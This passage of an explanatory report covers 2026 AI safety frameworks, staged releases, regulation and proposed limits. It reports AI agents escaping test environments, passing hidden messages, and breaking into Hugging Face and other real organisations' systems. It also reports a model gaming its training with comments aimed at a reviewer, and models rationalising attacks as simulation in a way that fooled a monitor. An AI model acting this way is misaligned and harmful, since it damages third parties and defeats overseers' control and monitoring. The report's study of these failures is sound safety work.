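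In July, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. After 7 August it also paused any work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

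OpenAI tested two kinds of safeguard before the release. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks in order to prevent misuse, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the requests it does not refuse. OpenAI also tested whether the model would break rules on its own by giving it very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none, though a model that recognised the test would get the same score.

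OpenAI also limited access by releasing the strongest cyber abilities first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged these limits would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. For a Critical model, however, the framework calls for a halt, and OpenAI halted only part of the work.

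OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Astra was only a suspected Critical model until the company confirmed the finding. The framework requires extra safeguards and extreme caution, rather than a halt, for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level. By 1 September the company had defined stricter controls and judged them sufficient. The framework does not require it to publish a standard before resuming.

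The order of events makes this defence weaker. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it said the framework would evolve, but it released Astra under the old text. It therefore decided what a Critical model needs when it already had a finished or nearly finished one to release, much as Anthropic had narrowed its security standard days before applying it.

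The Michael Dukakis Institute, an outside critic, credited OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, even against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI had set the threshold, used its own scale and done the assessment itself. In November, OpenAI began letting METR and three other organisations work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

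### A stated response time

The Astra documents set response times in minutes, which is rare in AI policies. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity appearing. If a serious security breach seems likely, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

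This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. No one managed to do that at Heathrow or Nicoll Highway. It also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Before the July incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Mount Polley's engineers also monitored closely only where they expected trouble.

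An hour may still be too long for software that acts in seconds. By November OpenAI had shortened part of the response, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Training now takes place without an internet connection, and if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Like the Swedish railway's devices when the track bed moved, this stop doesn't wait for a human decision. In other cases staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, but that doesn't include the time they take to decide.

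### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, as the latest version of its framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research.

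OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that argument entirely unpersuasive. Google keeps manipulation in its framework but calls the threshold for it exploratory.

Version 3.1 also added two lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One concerns weapons. The other applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess this risk, including in high-risk internal uses of the model.

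The alarm below each critical level works as follows:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is much more capable and the old safety argument may no longer hold.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets "marginally earlier" than the critical level.
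3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close the critical level is and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards and security.
4. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

Google says it needs the margin because a model might otherwise reach the critical level between assessments. It gives no figure, but says it may test more often or move the alert if progress makes the margin too small.

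The missing figure would have to cover the capability that models gain while safeguards are being built. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the critical level is 80 and each new model scores 15 points higher than the last. With an alert at 75, a model scoring 74 does not trigger it, and the next model scores 89. The alert has to be at 65 or below for at least one model to trigger it before the critical level. If the safeguards take two model generations to build, it has to be at 50 or below.

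The second delay matters because Google says it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level. That is fair, since it cannot always foresee what will be appropriate, but the margin then has to allow for designing the safeguards as well as installing them. Models can also follow each other quickly. Kavukcuoglu's (2026) announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, came out on 10 November, the month after Google's safety report on another Gemini 4 model, Argon.

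The fourth step resembles the relaxed alarms at Nicoll Highway. Google's rule is better because it first requires Google to find that the danger is still distant, but it does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that finding.

### What happens at a critical level

For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google may release a critical-level model outside the company only after it accepts a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Internal use and further development do not depend on those safeguards. For AI research, the safety case requirement also covers high-risk internal use. Google recommends a level of security for each threshold, but may accept a lower level if it judges that adequate, for example because it matches the security other developers apply to similar models.

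Google considers competitors' models in its ordinary risk assessment, whereas OpenAI needs a special clause to do so. If a public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It does not have to announce that it has relied on this argument, nor does it have to remain more careful than the competitor. Google also says that its security recommendations would be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopted them.

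Google does not name the "appropriate governance function" that decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the tracked levels and the stronger security as welcome, but it calls the governance section thin and says there is little accountability to outsiders.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro: an alert without a crossing

The documented case at Google is milder than Astra's. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that safeguards remained active.

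In its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, Google says it approached cyber risk by studying several real high-impact attacks, having experts estimate the cost of each step, and asking how much AI might reduce those costs. This ties the threshold to harm more directly than a test score does, but the result depends on the experts' estimates.

An alert like this is useful mainly the first time a model sets it off. Later models are usually more capable, so they will probably set it off too, and the alert can't show how much of the margin is left. From then on, protection depends on Google's judgement of the critical level itself.

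Judging that level is especially difficult for AI research. A model reaches the first research threshold when Google's use of it has substantially accelerated AI development. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, this threshold can be met only after the acceleration has happened, so any warning has to come from the alert. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration, although AI was automating parts of the research.

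### The two frameworks compared

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity observed | Ability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, tested before release and sometimes during training | Ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and evading oversight, tested before the first outside release and after large improvements |
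| Trigger | High, then Critical | Alert threshold, then critical level; lower tracked levels for some risks |
| Prepared action | High: security, and safeguards before release for weapons and cyberattacks. Critical: halt development until standards exist | Alert: response plan. Critical level: safety case before outside release, plus recommended security |
| Power to stop | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Unnamed "governance function" |
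| Rules for revision | Yearly review; leadership decides on advice. Safeguards may drop if a rival lacks them, with public notice | Yearly review by corporate bodies. Google may move alert thresholds, even after a model reaches one |

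## Releasing models in stages, and harm during testing

OpenAI and Google tie many of their safeguards to a model's release outside the company. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps, to more users or with more functions each time, and can observe the effects of one step before taking the next. OpenAI did this in 2019, four years before the first scaling policies, and Anthropic did it in a different form in 2026. But in 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and some of those models were never meant for release.

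### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text coherently for a page or more. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse, so it published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the limited release an experiment and said the company was not sure the decision was right.

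Larger versions, which generally produced more convincing text, followed over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives their sizes in parameters, another word for a model's weights.

| Step in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Little, since this was the first step |
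| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable; talk of misuse on public forums had declined |
| August | 774 million | In one group, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real newspaper articles; more than five groups had replicated the model |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's; extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda; no strong evidence of misuse |

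Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Four research institutions studied how readers reacted to the model's text, how terrorists might use it, how biased it was and whether software could detect it.

OpenAI did not specify in advance any result that would halt the next release. In May it listed factors it had considered, such as ease of use and the likelihood that others would publish similar models, but set no threshold for any of them. In August it said that it planned to release the full model in a few months, and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could plausibly change that plan. It did not say which findings or how much malicious use would change it.

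In August OpenAI thought that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful. On a website where people write a million posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them flags 50,000 posts a day by mistake, compared with 1,000 if it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent. By November OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. OpenAI judged that this was too low for the detector to work alone, but released the model anyway. If in August it had made 99.9 per cent accuracy a condition of release, the November result would have stopped the release.

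The readers' scores had a similar weakness. On a ten-point scale of credibility, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small size of the last increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve many small increases without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable.

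OpenAI had some good reasons to publish the model. Other developers had released larger ones since August, so withholding this one gave less protection than it had in February. The company also hoped that publication would help researchers build better detectors, and it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and that developers urgently needed principled frameworks for such decisions.

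People still disagree about what the episode showed. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in a new post about safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post subtly favoured releasing models unless OpenAI had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The absence of visible misuse in 2019 cannot settle that argument, because OpenAI could detect amateurs discussing the model in public but acknowledged that it could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals, who were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model.

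### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it decided this because of a large increase in capabilities. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers of computer systems.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations that could use it for defence. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The partners were to look for and repair flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable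 model.

Anthropic also wrote, in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that before widening access it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce and improve these safeguards with a less risky Opus model. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

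Anthropic went further than OpenAI had in 2019 by telling outsiders what had to happen before the public got access. But it set no measurable threshold, such as the share of dangerous requests the safeguards had to block, and it would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

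Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards for the public. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release theirs without protection. The restriction therefore gave organisations limited time. Most of that time now went to confirming each flaw, reporting it to whoever maintained the software, writing a repair and getting users to install it, rather than to finding flaws. Once attackers get an equally capable model, they can still exploit any flaw that the partners have found but not repaired.

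By the end of August Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5 with safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, with safeguards that block or limit them in risky areas. Vetted organisations can use the Mythos versions for security and biological research. In the latest generation, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic kept to the order it had announced, with safeguards before general access. But public safety now depends heavily on those safeguards, because anyone who defeats them can use the model that the company restricts.

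### What a developer can take back

Anthropic could widen access cautiously because Mythos Preview ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Users could query the model but never held its weights. A developer can withdraw this kind of access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Hosting also makes it easier to observe how people use a model. Anthropic by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, whereas OpenAI had to search public forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2.

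Withdrawing access stops further use, but it does not erase what users have learned or repair what they have damaged. Someone who has used a model to find a way into a hospital's computers still knows the way in after the developer closes their account.

Published weights can't be recalled. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, run them on their own machines and train the model to stop refusing requests. If OpenAI had found serious misuse of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it could have withheld the next version, but it couldn't have withdrawn the one already published.

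A leak has the same effect, and it can happen before the planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman and colleagues noted that sharing a model with more early partners makes an early leak or theft more likely, although more partners can also study it better.

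A developer can undo more before release than after it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, for example by adding comments addressed to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier saved version and changed the training tasks. This is close to what Peck wanted from a contingency measure, because the saved version was ready before anyone needed it and returning to it set training back only a few days.

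A developer can still change hosted access after release, much as an excavation crew can change the props. Publishing weights is irreversible, like building the excavation's wall, so the response time in the margin rule has no upper limit and no trigger level is early enough. The developer therefore needs sufficient evidence before it publishes the weights.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Staged release assumes that the first step is safe because the model is still inside the company. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them inside the company. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

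OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software, so it had turned off many of the safeguards it gives to customers. It relied mainly on an isolated test environment to contain them. OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents reach the internet and leave messages for one another without permission. An internal team notices some of this |
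| 27 June | A security alert goes off. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, staff find a serious compromise, repair the system and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
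| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 23 to 25 July | OpenAI locks down the weights and stops all work with the research model |

OpenAI's response took about eight weeks from the first observation in late May, or 23 days from the June alert. Most of that time passed before staff understood what was happening, and they then contained the agents within days. In June and early July they had treated the readings as a local fault, repaired it and carried on, much as the crews at Heathrow had patched the tunnel floor. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know that agents were passing messages to each other, although another team had seen this in May.

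The response took much longer than the time available to prevent the break-in. The agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, and the alert that led to the discovery came eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have left ample time for the 30-minute rule it has since adopted for severe alerts.

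Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack, although OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation and could redact the report.

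The design of the test made the behaviour more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. Agents stuck on a task rarely gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

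OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The engineers at Heathrow and Nicoll Highway had no rules this clear, and OpenAI's on-call staff also had to rely on their own judgement in June.

### Four incidents with Claude

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

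All four happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the internet available.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
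| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and took data | Recognised that the company was real but continued, in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 real systems ran, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped |

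Anthropic took far longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The earliest of the first three dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it, and the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic had mostly checked a sample of test records afterwards, and it might have taken even longer to find these cases if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

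A later search of about 481 million records found all four incidents again and no others of similar severity. Claude did much of the reviewing, which was probably the only practical way to read so many records, but the result therefore depends on how well one Claude model can judge another.

At first Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, because it thought the models had believed their instructions and the newest one had stopped when it recognised a real target. It changed its assessment in September after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real environment became stronger, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that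 suited their task and had pursued it recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The same problem affected one of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. An inclinometer can also fail, by drifting or breaking, but it measures the wall's tilt and does not have to evaluate an argument. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

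Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August Risk Report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

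### Making the test itself safe

Measuring a wall seldom makes it move. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is riskier, because testers remove safeguards and ask the model to do something harmful, often thousands of times. The nearest engineering equivalent is the trial at the Limehouse Link, where props were already in place 25 mm from the wall as a backup. Anthropic had relied largely on the set-up of the test environment for protection, and had no backup when that failed.

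Both companies had monitored security tests less thoroughly than model training and their staff's use of AI agents. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then built a system that responds when a model tries to leave the test environment by blocking the action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person.

It also asked outside testers to follow new practices:

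- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and check this before every test.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which systems the model may attack, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment.
- Monitor the model continuously, and end the test if it goes beyond those limits.

These measures would probably have prevented the four incidents, which all began with an internet connection that nobody knew about, but they may not cover every case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests, where testers had deliberately given it access. Some tests need internet access to be realistic. Anthropic says it will work with the testers in those cases to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

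### Keeping the strongest models inside

A developer can also keep a model for its own staff and never begin a staged release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which may keep some of its models inside the company for longer.

Internal use does remove some risks. Outsiders cannot ask the model for help with a weapon or an attack, and the developer can shut it down without cutting off customers. OpenAI locked down its research model within days of discovering the break-in. It could not have done this if it had published the weights.

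But the events of the summer showed that an internal model can still do harm outside the company. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only, and so was one of the four Claude models. Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards than released ones, as they did in these tests. Their weights are also worth stealing. Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and in the spring the company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

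Keeping a model inside the company also has disadvantages for people outside it. If Anthropic had reserved Mythos Preview for its own staff, the Glasswing partners could not have used it to find their 10,000 flaws, and other developers might still have built similar models within a year. Outsiders would also have had fewer chances to find problems with the model. Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems but did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI told it.

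## Laws and proposals for limits set outside the company

When only a company's own staff use an AI model, the company alone usually sets the trigger level, interprets the tests and decides whether to stop. Construction firms often have less freedom. Singapore's building authority approves a contractor's alarm levels before digging starts, and at the Moorgate shaft an independent checker had to agree before the crew could leave out a support. By late 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that give outsiders a role in these decisions about AI, though usually a small one. Legislators and AI companies were proposing stronger limits.

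### A duty to publish and follow one's own thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models' weights, and how it manages risk from models it uses only internally. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Act does not specify how capable a model may be before safeguards are required, or what those safeguards must be.

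New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

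The EU's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with it. Companies that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, and estimate when they will reach it. They must also leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that fail. The Code does not specify how wide the margin must be.

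| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the Code's rules |
| What outsiders see | Published framework; regular summaries to the state of the risk from internal use | Published framework; a new state office oversees compliance | Framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office, which can also test the model |
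| Who can order a stop | The Act gives no regulator this power | The Act gives no regulator this power | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
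| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

In all three laws, the state did set a threshold for the computing power used in training. This threshold determines which models the law covers, but not when a developer must add a safeguard or stop.

Requiring a company to follow its own framework has some value, since a company that ignores its published thresholds can now be breaking the law. But the company can still change those thresholds. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, and Anthropic published both on the day it withdrew its commitment to pause. That commitment may never have been legally binding, because Anthropic had written a separate compliance framework for SB 53. The requirement also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because breaches of imprecise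 promises are hard to prove.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53's maximum penalty is one thousandth of the Act's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. Under the EU rule, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

The reporting duties also have gaps. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it on that ground.

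### Amodei's compulsory wait

In his November essay, Amodei set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Government agencies or third parties they license would carry out mandatory tests. The evaluators would have "employee-like access". The government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's own policy once included such a block, but under Amodei's plan the company could not withdraw it.

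The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a capability threshold, the wait doesn't require anyone to show that the model is dangerous, so an ambiguous test cannot prevent it. In terms of the margin rule, the wait gives people time to find a problem before the model can speed up development.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days, which it may lengthen over time. The company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, so its November measures went further than a pause in public releases.

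Two weeks is short compared with how long such work has taken. Anthropic's scaling policy used to allow about a month for testing a model. OpenAI took nearly four weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. A 14-day wait would have ended before OpenAI had its answer, but a 60-day wait would have left about a month to act on it.

Even 90 days might not be enough to build a missing safeguard. A waiting period also ends on a set date, whatever the tests have found, so it protects people only if someone has the power to extend it. Amodei's plan would let the government do this by blocking a model.

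### The bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would act:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
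- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release works like Singapore's rule for excavations, where the builder has to persuade the authority before going ahead. But for AI this comes late, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. Evaluators inside the company could have seen the earlier alerts and objected, if they had access to the security tests and the authority to do so.

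Most of the SAFE AI draft would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to a suspected Critical one in about six months. If Congress wrote specific capability levels into the law, some could be out of date before they applied. A regulator that could revise the levels would avoid this problem but would face pressure to relax them.

Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. Reason magazine objected in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use. If Reason is correct, existing systems already exceed the Act's trigger level, so the Act would shut them down as well as block future ones.

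Congress may become more receptive to AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that such legislation has largely stalled in the United States, but that Democrats take control of both chambers in January. They could pass a bill in Congress, but the White House might resist it.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders want AI developers to agree on limits among themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before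 passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

They propose perplexity as a common measure, which their chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To measure perplexity, testers then give the model text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next.

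Suppose the text continues with two tokens, to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplied together they make 1/16. Because there are two tokens, the tester takes the square root, 1/4, and turns it upside down to get a perplexity of 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that had given each token a probability of 1/2 would score 2. For N tokens with probabilities p, the general formula is

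log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call the logarithm the pretraining loss, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

Pachocki's figures, converted here on the usual assumption that they are natural logarithms, cover a narrow range:

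| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | One that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models, from which he expects "further transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki does not know what the capabilities in the last row will be. He suggests that developers agree not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

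In Peck's terms, OpenAI has proposed a critical observation without a trigger level. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it or what would happen if a developer broke it. The milestone is also vague. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a developer that honours the limit might have to stop indefinitely, which would severely strain the agreement.

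### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit.

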